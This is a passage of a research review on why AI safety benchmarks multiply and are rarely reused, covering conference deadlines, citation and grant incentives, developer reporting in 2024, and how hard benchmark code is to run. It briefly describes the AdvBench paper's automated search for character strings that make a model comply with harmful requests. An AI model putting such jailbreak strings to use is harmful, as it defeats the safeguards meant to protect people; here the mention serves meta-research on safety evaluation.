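I'm not fully convinced by this. A slow study is more likely to finish after its model has been discontinued, so leaving out discontinued families also leaves out many of the studies that delay has affected most. Only 22 randomised trials remained in the comparison. The comparison does show that some careful studies manage to test current models, but it can't rule out a large effect of slow research.

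In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) compared the best model tested in each of 18,574 evaluation papers, mostly in applied fields such as medicine and education, with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

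Most papers don't say when the testing happened, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and 3.83 when they assumed a full year. By a rough calculation from their figures, about 30% of the gap at publication opened up after testing if the delay was 180 days, and about 75% if it was a year. That range is too wide to say whether slow publishing or the choice of older models accounts for most of the gap, and Gringras and Salahshoor make no estimate of their own.

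Conference calendars are one of several causes of old results. Researchers also test old models because these models are cheap, familiar or already in use, and faster review would not change that.

### Why a deadline suits a new dataset

How a deadline affects which project a team chooses is easier to reason about than to measure. Suppose the Refuse-200 team starts work in January, aiming for the 6 May deadline, and has two ideas for a paper.

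The first is to build the benchmark. Writing 200 requests, running a dozen models and checking a judge takes a few months at most, and SafetyFlow's agents can assemble a much larger set of prompts in four days. The team can be fairly sure of having something to submit, because whatever the scores are, the paper will contain a dataset, a table of results and a claim to be first. If time runs short, it can drop a topic or two.

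The second idea is to find out whether models with high refusal rates on an existing benchmark also give less help to people who pursue harmful aims over a long conversation. The team would have to recruit participants, decide what counts as help, and have people read and label the conversations. The track's guidelines also require proof of ethical approval and fair pay for studies of this kind, which is reasonable but takes time. If the answer was unclear, the team would need more participants. A half-finished study like this is rarely worth publishing, whereas a team that had finished only half of Refuse-200 would still have a 100-item benchmark.

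The models also change while the second study is running. If a company withdraws one of them, the team may have to redo part of the work. When the paper is finished, a reviewer may object that nobody uses those models any more.

A team that missed the NeurIPS deadline of 15 May 2025 by two weeks had to wait almost a year for the next one, on 6 May 2026. The track's founders originally offered two deadlines, in June and August 2021, to allow "near-continuous submission". By 2025 the track had a single deadline, the same as the main conference's.

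Another rule favours work that is complete and public by the deadline. Data and code must be in final form by then, and NeurIPS (2026) warns that it may remove a paper if later changes to the dataset invalidate the reviews. Authors may keep some items private to prevent contamination, but the public part must be the paper's main contribution.

Long studies are still possible. Other conferences have deadlines at other times of year, so the wait for the next one may be only a few months. Some journals take papers all year round, and NeurIPS (2026) announced that it had invited 88 journal papers to that year's meetings, 64 of them from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. A team could spend two years on a validation study, submit it to a journal when ready, and still present it at NeurIPS. Some validation work is also quick. Comparing two existing judge models on the same responses might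 take less time than writing a new benchmark.

The argument would be stronger with data on how long different kinds of paper take, how many projects researchers abandon, or whether validation studies are more common in venues without deadlines. Without such data, it is only a plausible explanation of why a researcher with four months to spare would build Refuse-200.

### Did the track create the supply?

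The new NeurIPS track's founders set out to change what researchers found worth doing, and they appear to have succeeded. The main evidence is that NeurIPS went from fewer than five dataset papers a year to 174 accepted papers in the track, though the second figure also includes other kinds of work.

But the first deadline fell in early June of the track's first year, so many authors must have already been working on their datasets or had papers that other reviewers had rejected. At least at first, the track gave them a place to publish existing work.

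The growth in safety benchmarks also does not closely match the track's timing. Röttger and colleagues' yearly counts barely changed between 2021, the track's first year, and 2022, then jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. A new place to publish would not by itself explain the two-year delay and sudden rise, although some authors may have needed time to notice the track and plan for it.

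Most safety datasets also appeared elsewhere:

| Where the dataset appeared | Number of 144 |
|---|---|
| Conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), including EMNLP | 68 |
| NeurIPS | 18 |
| ICLR and ICML, two other machine-learning conferences | 15 |
| Other venues | 11 |
| Preprint only | 28 |
| Blog post only | 4 |

NeurIPS papers, including those from its main track, account for 18 of the catalogue's datasets, or one in eight. Without them, the catalogue would still show a steep rise in 2023. The 28 preprints are harder to interpret, since some were probably still under review when Röttger and colleagues stopped counting in December 2024.

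Counting only accepted papers may understate the influence of NeurIPS, because people also build benchmarks for conferences that reject them. At acceptance rates of 25% to 36%, 18 accepted datasets would imply between 32 and 54 rejected ones. If all of those had later appeared at another conference or as preprints, NeurIPS would have played some part in up to half of the catalogue. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that we can't determine the influence of NeurIPS from the table alone.

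The slower growth in 2025 is just as ambiguous. Submissions rose by less than 10%, after rising by 84% the year before. Perhaps the supply of people with datasets to publish was running out. Or stricter hosting rules and a lower acceptance rate may have deterred some of them, which would mean that incentives do matter. Counts of safety benchmarks for 2025 are too unreliable to show whether their production also slowed.

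Benchmarks also multiply for reasons that have little to do with conferences. Vanschoren observes that most AI research communities have been moving towards fewer datasets, and suggests that language model benchmarks may be an exception "due to rapid saturation". On this view, researchers keep making new tests because models soon score near the maximum on the old ones, and they would make many even if no conference offered a track for them.

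The track most likely made dataset work more respectable and drew some researchers into it, but ChatGPT and the models that followed contributed much more to the surge in safety benchmarks. Conferences in general may still matter a good deal, since seven in ten of the catalogued datasets appeared at an ACL or leading machine-learning conference, where authors face the same pressure to finish something new by a deadline.

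The 2026 rules offer a better test than any of the figures so far of whether what conferences ask for affects what researchers make. If the share of accepted papers with new datasets falls well below 84%, and the missing benchmarks don't appear at ACL conferences or as preprints instead, then the effect is real. If they do appear there, the rules will have changed only what the track publishes.

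## Do citations and grants favour new benchmarks?

Conference acceptance is one reward for making a benchmark, and citations may be another. Researchers who run an existing benchmark normally cite the paper that introduced it, so a popular benchmark can earn citations for years with no further work from its authors. A common argument is that this gives researchers a reason to build their own. If the Refuse-200 team had only run XSTest on a dozen models, XSTest would have gained the citation.

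This argument relies on citations from reuse, which is rare in a field where everyone builds their own benchmark. Authors would have to expect citations from people who never run their benchmark, or believe that theirs will be one of the few that people do run. The incentive also depends on what they would otherwise have written. If a benchmark paper earns thirty citations but a paper on a new jailbreak would have earned fifty, citations favour the jailbreak paper.

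### 31 benchmarks against 382 other papers

In 2026 a team of researchers made roughly this comparison, using 31 papers that introduced a benchmark and 382 that did not. All the papers were about jailbreaks, hallucination (a model stating something false as fact) or prompt injection (text inserted into a model's input to divert it from its task).

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the team mainly compared papers by citation density, the average number of citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. Benchmark papers averaged 0.095 citations per day (about 35 a year), compared with 0.114 (about 42 a year) for the other papers.

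A few famous papers can distort an average, so the team also compared ranks. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen benchmark paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-benchmark paper, minus the chance that it scores lower. Zero means neither kind has an advantage.

| Measure | Benchmark advantage | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per day | 0.11 | −0.09 to 0.31 |
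| Total citations | 0.13 | −0.07 to 0.32 |
| GitHub stars per day | 0.30 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Total GitHub stars | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |

Both intervals for citations include zero, so benchmarks had no statistically significant citation advantage. The team's conclusion that any real difference must be small is a little too confident, because an interval reaching 0.31 is compatible with a citation advantage about as large as the one measured for stars per day. Still, the data don't show the large citation advantage that the common argument depends on.

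Benchmarks did better on GitHub stars, which users click to bookmark or endorse a code repository. This is unsurprising, since anyone who wants to run a benchmark needs its files. On average, however, the other papers had about 55 more stars, presumably because a few of them were extremely popular.

The result also varied by topic. Benchmarks on jailbreaks and prompt injection averaged more citations per day than other papers on those topics, while benchmarks on hallucination averaged far fewer than other hallucination papers. With only 31 papers divided among three topics, each group is too small to draw strong conclusions from these differences.

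Incentives also depend on what researchers believe. The team surveyed 42 people with experience in language model safety. Seventeen said benchmarks have more influence on average than other work, 21 said other work has more, and 4 were unsure. The sample is small and the respondents volunteered, but they did not generally believe that benchmarks have more influence.

### Prominent authors and working code

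Among the 31 benchmarks, papers with more prominent authors tended to be cited more. The team measured prominence by the h-index, which is 40 for a researcher with 40 papers cited at least 40 times each. The highest h-index among a paper's authors had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the paper's citation density, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

Fame may attract citations, or well-known researchers may make better benchmarks. The team could not separate these explanations. If fame matters most, a newcomer should expect far fewer citations than a famous researcher would get for the same benchmark. Yet the 101 institutions with a single dataset in Röttger and colleagues' catalogue suggest that newcomers keep making benchmarks. Citations seem unlikely to be their main motive, unless they overestimate their chances or have a famous co-author.

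Benchmarks whose code the testers could run also had a higher citation density than benchmarks with no accessible code (p = 0.004). There was no clear difference between benchmarks with working code and those with broken code, perhaps because only about a tenth of the benchmarks had code that would not run at all. Scores for coding style and maintainability did not correlate significantly with citations. An author who wants citations therefore has some reason to release code that works at publication, but little apparent reason to make it easy for others to repair later.

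These results are all correlations, so they don't show why anyone chose to write a benchmark. The common argument is about citations that continue for years, but the sample covers only the first year or two. It ends in November 2024, and nearly all of its benchmarks came out in 2023 or 2024. Every benchmark in the sample appeared on well-known community lists of safety papers, so the most obscure ones are probably missing. Including them would more likely lower the average than raise it.

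### Why do people cite AdvBench?

AdvBench, a set of harmful requests and statements released in 2023, shows how hard it can be to infer use from citations. Solanke reports that its paper has more than 2,600 citations, although it is still a preprint.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* doesn't mention a benchmark in its title. Its main contribution was an automated way to find strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. The harmful requests needed to test this attack came from AdvBench.

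A later paper might cite this work because it ran the AdvBench requests, used the attack, proposed a defence against the attack, or mentioned jailbreaks in its introduction. Each counts as one citation, so finding out how many of the 2,600 citing papers ran AdvBench would mean reading them, or at least searching their methods sections.

Papers like this also make it harder to compare benchmark papers with other papers. If researchers class the AdvBench paper as an attack paper, citations from people who used its requests will make attack papers look more rewarding. If they class it as a benchmark paper, they will overestimate the rewards of writing benchmarks, because some of its citations are for the attack.

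### A small chance of becoming the standard

AdvBench is also an outlier. Solanke sorts 195 benchmarks into four tiers and places only 7 in "Popular", the tier for benchmarks that are clearly a community standard or have strong citation numbers. The other three tiers describe complexity, so the remaining 188 benchmarks are not necessarily unpopular, and the boundary involves some judgment. Still, if the label is roughly right, about one benchmark in 28 becomes a standard.

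Such odds could motivate authors even if the typical benchmark gains nothing. Suppose that one benchmark in 28 earned 2,600 citations and the rest earned 30 each. The average would be about 122, although 27 teams would get only 30. The 2,600 figure is generous, because few standards are likely to match AdvBench. The gamble becomes more sensible as benchmarks take fewer resources to make, and a team using model-written or recycled items can make one with very few.

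The comparison of 31 benchmarks can't show whether creating a new benchmark is a good bet for earning citations. Together they had about 950 citations, so none was close to AdvBench's current total. But if one benchmark in 28 becomes highly cited, a random sample of 31 would have about a one-in-three chance of including none that do.

A more serious problem is that a paper on a new attack or defence can also become famous. Three of the survey's respondents said that work other than benchmarks can be more successful than a benchmark, but can also do very badly. Hope of a big success may explain why people write ambitious papers, but not why they choose benchmarks in particular.

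Authors also have limited control over which benchmark becomes a standard. Eriksson and colleagues say that researchers often introduce a benchmark alongside a new model, and that the benchmark spreads if the model becomes popular, whether or not anyone intended it as a standard. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the main test for image recognition after a competition based on it had unexpected success. AdvBench, which was introduced alongside an attack rather than a model, may have spread in a similar way. On this account, a researcher who wants to create a standard has a better chance by attaching some test items to an exciting method than by publishing a careful benchmark on its own.

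Nobody appears to have asked benchmark authors how much they consider citations and grants when deciding to build a new benchmark. Their answers would be useful, although few would say they built one for the citations.

### Prizes and grants for new benchmarks

Funders' motives are easier to establish because funders say publicly what they want to support. The clearest example of funding that favours new benchmarks is SafeBench, a competition run by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and paid for by the foundation Schmidt Sciences. It opened in March 2024 and offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Benchmarks released before the opening date were ineligible. Entrants had to make their code and data public unless the benchmark dealt with a dangerous capability, and each benchmark had to distinguish safety clearly from general capability.

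The competition drew nearly 100 entries, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, which also announced the winners. The prize money averaged about $2,500 per entry, which would not pay for much research time. Entrants could submit papers they had already written, so some of the money probably rewarded work that would have happened anyway. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, as well as Anthropic, had already used at least one of the winners, Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking tasks.

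The same organisation had earlier offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total for benchmark ideas, with entries due by August 2023. According to a later comment on a Center for AI Safety forum announcement of that prize, the competition was cancelled, probably because its funding was cut.

Much larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. In late 2023 it invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents. It expected to pay between $300,000 and $3 million per project and granted $25 million in all. One grant of $1,045,620 went to Princeton University for a software engineering benchmark.

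In this call, Open Philanthropy wanted to know what agents could do when they didn't refuse, including whether they could steal money or speed up AI research. Refuse-200 would have been ineligible because it tests text replies rather than actions, and so would a test of whether agents resist jailbreaks or behave ethically. The benchmarks Open Philanthropy funded are therefore mostly capability tests with a safety purpose, and few would appear in a catalogue of chat prompts.

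A second call, open until 1 April 2025, offered $200,000 to $5 million per grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*. It covered harder benchmarks, research on how to evaluate models, and better access for outside testers.

Governments and companies have paid for this kind of work too, usually as part of wider programmes:

- The UK government's AI Security Institute has a Challenge Fund that offers up to £200,000 per project for safety and security research, including new evaluations.
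- AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists several evaluation projects among those chosen from over 100 proposals.
- Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and the UK research agency ARIA joined a $10 million call in 2026 for work on the risks of interacting AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* includes evaluating those risks among its aims, but does not limit the money to benchmarks.

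In July 2024, Anthropic also offered to pay outside organisations for new evaluations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) portrayed the offer as an attempt to prove that the company's models were the best in the business. Anthropic said independent evaluations were essential for assessing risks. The Stack noted that it was not immediately clear how the company would share the results with the rest of the industry.

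In a review of about 100 papers critical of benchmarks, Eriksson and colleagues describe benchmarks as a marketing tool that helps companies attract customers and investors. They argue that competition rewards new models and high scores more than thorough evaluation, and gives companies little reason to look for weaknesses in their own work. They also observe that many benchmarks come from industry and focus on tasks with a high economic payoff rather than on ethics or safety.

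Commercial competition explains capability benchmarks better than safety benchmarks. A company that wants to claim it beats its rivals needs a test that they have also taken, so this competition should favour a few shared benchmarks. Commercial motives might still encourage new safety benchmarks if companies prefer tests on which their own models do well. But companies working alone produced only 30 of the 144 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' catalogue, so this preference can't account for most of them.

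### What the money required

Funders have asked for validity more often than one might expect. Open Philanthropy made construct validity one of three priorities in its first call. It preferred tasks from real professions, and wanted anyone proposing a game or other artificial setting to give a compelling argument that scores would reflect real-world impact. In the second call, construct validity was a requirement, according to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*. Applicants also had to follow good scientific practice, for example by keeping some test items private and checking whether models did better on the public ones.

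These conditions mostly concern a benchmark's design. An applicant could meet them by giving good reasons for the choice of tasks, without first showing that high scores predict anything outside the test. SafeBench required less, according to the list of prizes *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*. The list gives six judging criteria, which include clear assessment of safety, suitable difficulty and working code, but not separate evidence of validity.

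Schmidt Sciences has since moved closer to paying for that evidence. The aims of its 2026 call include evaluations with construct validity and predictive validity (the latter meaning that scores predict how a model will behave later or elsewhere), according to Oregon State University's summary, *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI Grant*. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offers grants of one to three years that can exceed $5 million. That is enough time and money for the long study of harmful conversations that the Refuse-200 team could not fit in before its conference deadline.

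Neither the SafeBench announcement nor either Open Philanthropy call requires developers to maintain a benchmark after finishing it. Grants under the first Open Philanthropy call were to last between six months and two years, so many would end just as outside users began to report broken code. That call also let applicants sacrifice low cost, easy setup and exact reproducibility for more realistic tasks. This choice is defensible, but a benchmark that costs thousands of dollars per task and gives different results on each run will be harder for others to reuse.

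Some funders object to constant reinvention. Founders Pledge, which made five grants for AI testing in the first half of 2026, argues that results should be comparable across models and laboratories, and that each round of testing should build on the last. In its second call, Open Philanthropy invited applicants to convert good existing evaluations to Inspect, a free software framework from the AI Security Institute, and to make uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks.

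Grants probably did not start the surge in safety benchmarks. Production jumped in 2023, but Open Philanthropy's first call for proposals and the AI Safety Fund came at the end of that year, and SafeBench followed in 2024. The money may have helped sustain production afterwards, especially of costly agent benchmarks.

Researchers may also prefer building benchmarks when a funder will pay for other work. A week before the second Open Philanthropy call closed, a staff member wrote in *Evals projects I'd like to see* that the funder had received many strong proposals for new benchmarks, and asked for more proposals on the science of evaluation and on access for outside testers. The post doesn't give the number of proposals in each category, but all three categories were open to the same applicants on the same terms.

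## How often are published safety benchmarks reused?

Conferences accept benchmark papers and funders award grants before other people have had a chance to run the benchmark, so neither publication nor funding depends on reuse. The easiest place to look for reuse is the documents that developers publish when they release a model.

### What developers reported in 2024

Röttger and colleagues looked for safety results in the technical reports, blog posts or model cards of the leading language models of July 2024. They started from the top 50 entries on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking people which of two responses they prefer. Some entries were versions of the same model, so the 50 entries covered 29 separate releases.

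Thirteen of the 29 releases came with no safety results. One was OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model on the list, whose announcement mentioned safety measures but gave no numbers. Of the other 16, five had results only on open datasets, three only on the developer's private data, and eight on both.

Developers reported results on 14 open datasets across all the releases, and six of those datasets appeared only once. Google tested one model, Gemma 2, on seven of the 14. The table shows the five datasets that appeared most often and how many of nine popular benchmark suites included each.

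| Dataset | What it tests | Releases (of 29) | Suites (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Repeating common human falsehoods | 8 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias in answers to questions | 6 | 3 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | Toxic text completions | 3 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Toxic text completions | 3 | 2 or fewer |
| AnthropicRedTeam | Responses to varied attacks | 3 | 2 or fewer |

Even the figure for TruthfulQA overstates its use in safety testing, because developers often presented it as a test of capability. All five datasets date from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the catalogue dates from 2023 or later. RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen also test how a model continues a piece of text, which suited early language models better than it suits chatbots, since people mostly use chatbots by asking questions or giving instructions.

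The 14 datasets that developers used amount to 16% of the roughly 85 that were out by the end of 2023. They are 10% of all 144 datasets in the catalogue, but the catalogue runs to December 2024, and developers can't test a model on a dataset that doesn't exist yet. Both percentages are rough, partly because developers may run benchmarks without reporting the results.

The benchmark suites used more datasets but had few in common. Six of the nine were general collections, such as Stanford University's HELM Classic, and three focused on safety. The nine suites used 26 open safety datasets in total, 17 of which appeared in only one suite. A suite called TrustLLM combined 11 datasets, five of which no other suite included.

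Some of this variety makes sense because the suites covered different risks. TrustLLM tested for bias and for compliance with malicious instructions, but not for knowledge of chemical weapons, which another suite tested.

At least four datasets (TruthfulQA, BBQ, RealToxicityPrompts and XSTest) appeared in both a model release and a suite. The releases and suites together therefore used at most 36 different datasets, so at least 108 of the 144 appeared in neither.

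### More recent evidence

Companies have released many models since 2024, so the figures from that year are now mainly of historical interest. Individual documents give only limited evidence of what has changed. For example, Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3.5 reported results on XSTest. A later Anthropic card describes a "standard set" of safety evaluations, but it is unclear whether that set includes public benchmarks.

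Someone could fairly easily repeat the exercise for 2026 by listing the public safety benchmarks in each large developer's latest system card and counting how many appear in more than one card. The result would still describe what developers report, which may differ from what they run.

A newer study, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers benchmarks of all kinds. It reviewed 61 official documents that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba released between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks that appeared in at least one document.

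They were selecting benchmarks for a study of saturation and kept a benchmark from these documents only if it appeared in at least five of them. Their final sample of 60 doesn't show how many benchmarks passed this test, because they also removed those that use images or lack good public rankings, and added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests.

Only two of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, TruthfulQA and AIR-Bench, are mainly about safety. BBQ is missing, even though it was the second most common safety dataset in the 2024 releases. This suggests that few safety benchmarks have the long public record of scores that the best-known capability benchmarks have. It doesn't prove that developers ignored safety benchmarks, because the study needed up-to-date scores for many models, and a benchmark can have several users without anyone keeping a public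 ranking.

Akhtar and colleagues also searched for highly cited benchmark papers. Starting from 186 papers, they found only two text benchmarks they hadn't already collected. The most cited language benchmarks therefore seem to be largely the ones developers use. This may not hold for safety benchmarks, because they searched for general phrases such as "LLM benchmark". The heavily cited AdvBench, for instance, wasn't among the five datasets developers reported most often in 2024.

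None of these counts covers research papers, where much of the reuse probably happens. People who invent a new attack or defence need harmful requests to test it on, and the easiest source is an existing benchmark. As with AdvBench, citation counts don't show how often this happens.

### What benchmark makers know about their users

The people who make a benchmark might know whether anyone runs it. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks. Four worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and two had substantial experience of both. Their work covered mental health, bias and toxicity, human well-being, differences in people's values, and evaluation methods.

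The interviews took place by video between November 2025 and January 2026 and lasted about an hour each. The interviewers asked participants which benchmarks they had helped build, which they regularly used, and how these fitted into their work. Most of the remaining questions were about what happens to a benchmark when the meaning of a harm changes. Three of the researchers then read all the transcripts, labelled passages by topic and grouped the labels into themes.

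The participants wanted developers to use safety benchmarks to improve models, track progress and compare one company's models with another's. One participant also thought benchmarks could hold developers to account, because the developers would not have written the tests.

But the participants often couldn't tell whether any of this was happening. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, but "didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Even two participants who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with real clients lacked feedback about wider use. For one of them, this was a reason not to keep the benchmark up to date.

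The participants in industry did not use published benchmarks in the safety evaluations that informed their companies' decisions. They relied on internal tests, records of how people used the product, user feedback, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One thought that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks for public relations. Another worried that the scores could give developers a false sense of safety.

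Five people are too few to show how common any of this is, and most of them came from the researchers' own professional networks or responded to posts on social media. Benchmarks can also have users their authors don't know about. Someone can download Refuse-200, for example, and run it every week without ever writing to its authors.

The interviews are compatible with the 13 releases in 2024 that reported results on open datasets. A company can publish a BBQ score so that readers can compare its model with others, and still base its own decisions on internal tests. The score would appear in the release documents but might not come up in an interview about how the company makes decisions.

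### Why practitioners build their own tests

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) offers some reasons for this preference, drawn from a larger set of interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but they differed on what a good score showed. For researchers, a higher score could be enough to show that a new method worked. One said that an academic paper wouldn't get published if its method didn't beat the benchmark. This encourages reuse, since a method can only beat earlier scores on a benchmark that somebody has already run.

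People who worked on products or policy usually wanted more evidence. A software developer had never seen anyone base a launch decision on a benchmark score. But a research scientist in a product team said that when scores fell unexpectedly, colleagues sometimes worked late to fix the model before its release. In general, a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good one was to get it approved.

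One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but is a poor guide to which of two people is healthier. By this reasoning, a company could learn a good deal from running the same private test on every version of its model, even though nobody outside the company could compare the results with another company's.

Practitioners had a further reason to write their own safety tests. The same research scientist found public benchmarks unsuitable because the team defined safety by the company's policy, which was "specific to our company". If one company lets its chatbot give legal advice and another doesn't, a public benchmark that labels legal advice as unsafe will be wrong for one of them. The companies could drop or relabel the items they disagree with, but then their scores would no longer be comparable.

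Hardy and colleagues also compared the interviews with a theory of technology adoption that has four conditions: people must expect the technology to be useful, find it easy to use, believe that others want them to use it, and have the necessary support. Public benchmarks generally met the last three conditions. They failed on usefulness, at least for people in product and policy jobs.

If this is right, clearer instructions and working code would not be enough to make companies run more safety benchmarks. But the interviews were about AI benchmarks in general, including famous ones such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Companies might also skip a little-known safety benchmark with broken code because it is hard to run.

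### How heavy reuse and neglect can coexist

All this seems to contradict the complaint that researchers kept reusing the same few datasets, which led NeurIPS to create its datasets track. Koch and colleagues tested that complaint with data from Papers With Code, a website that linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. They studied 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis, from 2015 to 2020.

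For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. It equals the average difference between any two datasets in how many papers used them, divided by twice the average number of uses per dataset. The result is 0 if papers used every dataset equally often and 1 if they all used the same one.

By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60 for dataset use, close to the 0.63 that the World Bank gives for income in South Africa, the most unequal country on its list. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after allowing for the size and age of each task. Researchers kept making new datasets during this period, but others used them less.

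Language research was a partial exception. Concentration rose more slowly there, if at all, and researchers more often used datasets made for their own task. In at least half of the language tasks, 76% or more of the datasets were made for that task, compared with a median of about 53% in computer vision. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be smaller or easier to label or obtain. Most safety benchmarks consist of text, so the same explanation could apply to them.

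*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used the same website and found that some benchmarks were heavily reused while others were neglected. Of 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, only 51% had results from three or more different dates. The most-used 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. The website didn't record every result, so some benchmarks that looked neglected may have had more users.

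Neither study covers the surge in safety benchmarks after 2022. Koch and colleagues also left out every dataset that nobody but its creators had used, and for safety benchmarks that choice makes an enormous difference. Among the 14 datasets in the 2024 model releases, the Gini coefficient is about 0.4, which is less concentrated than the median task in their study. If we add the roughly 70 other datasets that were out by the end of 2023, with zero uses each, it rises to about 0.9. (This is a rough calculation, because three of the 14 could have appeared in either two or three releases.)

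Developers reported results for only a small group of safety datasets, and they spread their attention fairly widely within that group. Whether benchmark use is too concentrated or too scattered therefore depends on whether we count the datasets with no reported results.

Most safety benchmarks could go unused even if every developer chose sensibly. Suppose there are 100 benchmarks, and 30 developers each run three of them. Each developer picks the two that its rivals have already reported, so that people can compare the models, and one that suits its own product. Those two benchmarks get 30 users each. The other 98 share the remaining 30 uses, so at least 68 of them get none.

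The next developer will find two benchmarks with 30 published scores and many with none, and will probably pick the same two. Koch and colleagues call this a "Matthew effect", in which successful benchmarks become more successful. A new benchmark could be better than those two and still struggle to attract its first users, because they would have no other scores to compare theirs with.

Popularity is weak evidence that a benchmark suits its purpose. Koch and colleagues found that only about 7% of the image-generation papers they examined tested models on datasets made for that task. By 2021, two of the eight datasets most used in face-recognition research had been withdrawn by their creators, one because of serious ethical violations.

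### Innocent reasons for low reuse

Many safety datasets have few potential users. Of the 144 that Röttger and colleagues catalogued, 25 cover a single narrow risk and ten are only in Chinese. In nine of the older ones, the model fills in a missing word or finishes a sentence, a format designed for earlier models. Developers may have good reasons to ignore these datasets, which may still be valuable to the few people who need them.

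Licences can also limit reuse. Fifteen of the datasets prohibit commercial use, and another fifteen had no stated licence at the end of 2024. A company's lawyers might reasonably object to using either kind, although some developers may regard internal testing as research.

Other datasets may have already served their purpose. One set of 200 harmful questions came from a study of whether models behave less safely when they reason step by step before answering. The researchers didn't need anyone else to run the questions once they had their result, although repeating the test on newer models could still be useful.

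When newer benchmarks recycle a dataset's items, those items can remain in use after people stop running the original dataset. For example, a system card might mention SALAD-Bench but not Do-Not-Answer, which supplied some of SALAD-Bench's questions. Counting benchmark names therefore understates how often people use older items.

These reasons don't fully explain why so few datasets are used. The catalogue includes 53 datasets that cover several kinds of safety risk, but developers reported results on only 14 datasets of any kind, so at least 39 of the broad ones appeared in no release, though some of them came out after July 2024. But no developer needs 53 broad safety tests. Most would go unused even if all of them were excellent, and the share in use would fall with each new one published.

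Private tests are the hardest explanation to assess. A company can base them on its own rules and its customers' actual questions, and can keep them out of training data more easily than a public benchmark. But they can also be poor tests, or easy for the company's own models to pass. Li and colleagues note that companies rarely share such tests or let outsiders examine them. Of the 16 releases in 2024 that included safety results, 11 used undisclosed private data, so readers couldn't judge whether these tests were better than the public ones.

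Private tests don't help a customer compare models from different companies, and public benchmarks didn't help much in 2024 either. The 29 releases form 406 pairs. TruthfulQA appeared in eight releases, which gives 28 pairs with a result on the same dataset. BBQ adds at most 15 pairs, and the six other datasets that appeared more than once add at most 18. So for at least 345 pairs (85%), a customer would have found no public safety dataset in both release documents.

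## Who keeps safety benchmarks working, and who could pay for it?

Anyone who chooses a public benchmark still has to get it running. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how hard this is for the 31 benchmarks whose citations they had compared with those of other papers.

Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, worked separately on a server with four high-end graphics processors. They followed each repository's instructions, ran its example scripts, and gave up if the code still failed after four hours of setup and debugging. When their results differed, the team recorded the better one. The testing took more than 220 hours.

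| Result | Benchmarks (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Ran without changes | 12 |
| Ran after repairs | 9 |
| Had code that neither researcher could run | 3 |
| Had a repository without code, for example only data | 3 |
| Had no public repository | 4 |

Chu and colleagues got code running for 68% of the benchmarks, including 39% that ran without changes. They also say that 61% of the repositories need modification, but that figure includes the seven benchmarks with no code. Half of the 24 benchmarks with code ran as published.

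Only 16% of the benchmarks had a flawless installation guide. The most common problems were mismatched library versions and scripts that pointed to nonexistent folders. Even when the scripts worked, debugging and running them took about two hours on average, and people with less experience would probably need longer.

Benchmark authors still shared their code more often than other researchers on the same topics, and updated it more often. About 87% of the benchmark papers had a public repository, compared with 44% of the other papers. The problem seems to lie more with research software in general than with benchmark authors being especially careless.

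### How two repairs can produce two scores

OpenAI offers a software library for sending prompts to its models. Version 1.0.0 replaced the commands that older programs used. Of the 27 benchmark repositories, 21 used the library, and six of those had compatibility problems. Four relied on the old commands without stating which version they needed, so a new user would install the latest version and the code would fail. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version worked.

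One of the two researchers repaired these benchmarks by rewriting the commands according to OpenAI's migration guide. The other wrote code to translate the old commands, or altered the library itself. Both methods produced running code, but a reader couldn't have told from the final scores alone which one a researcher had used.

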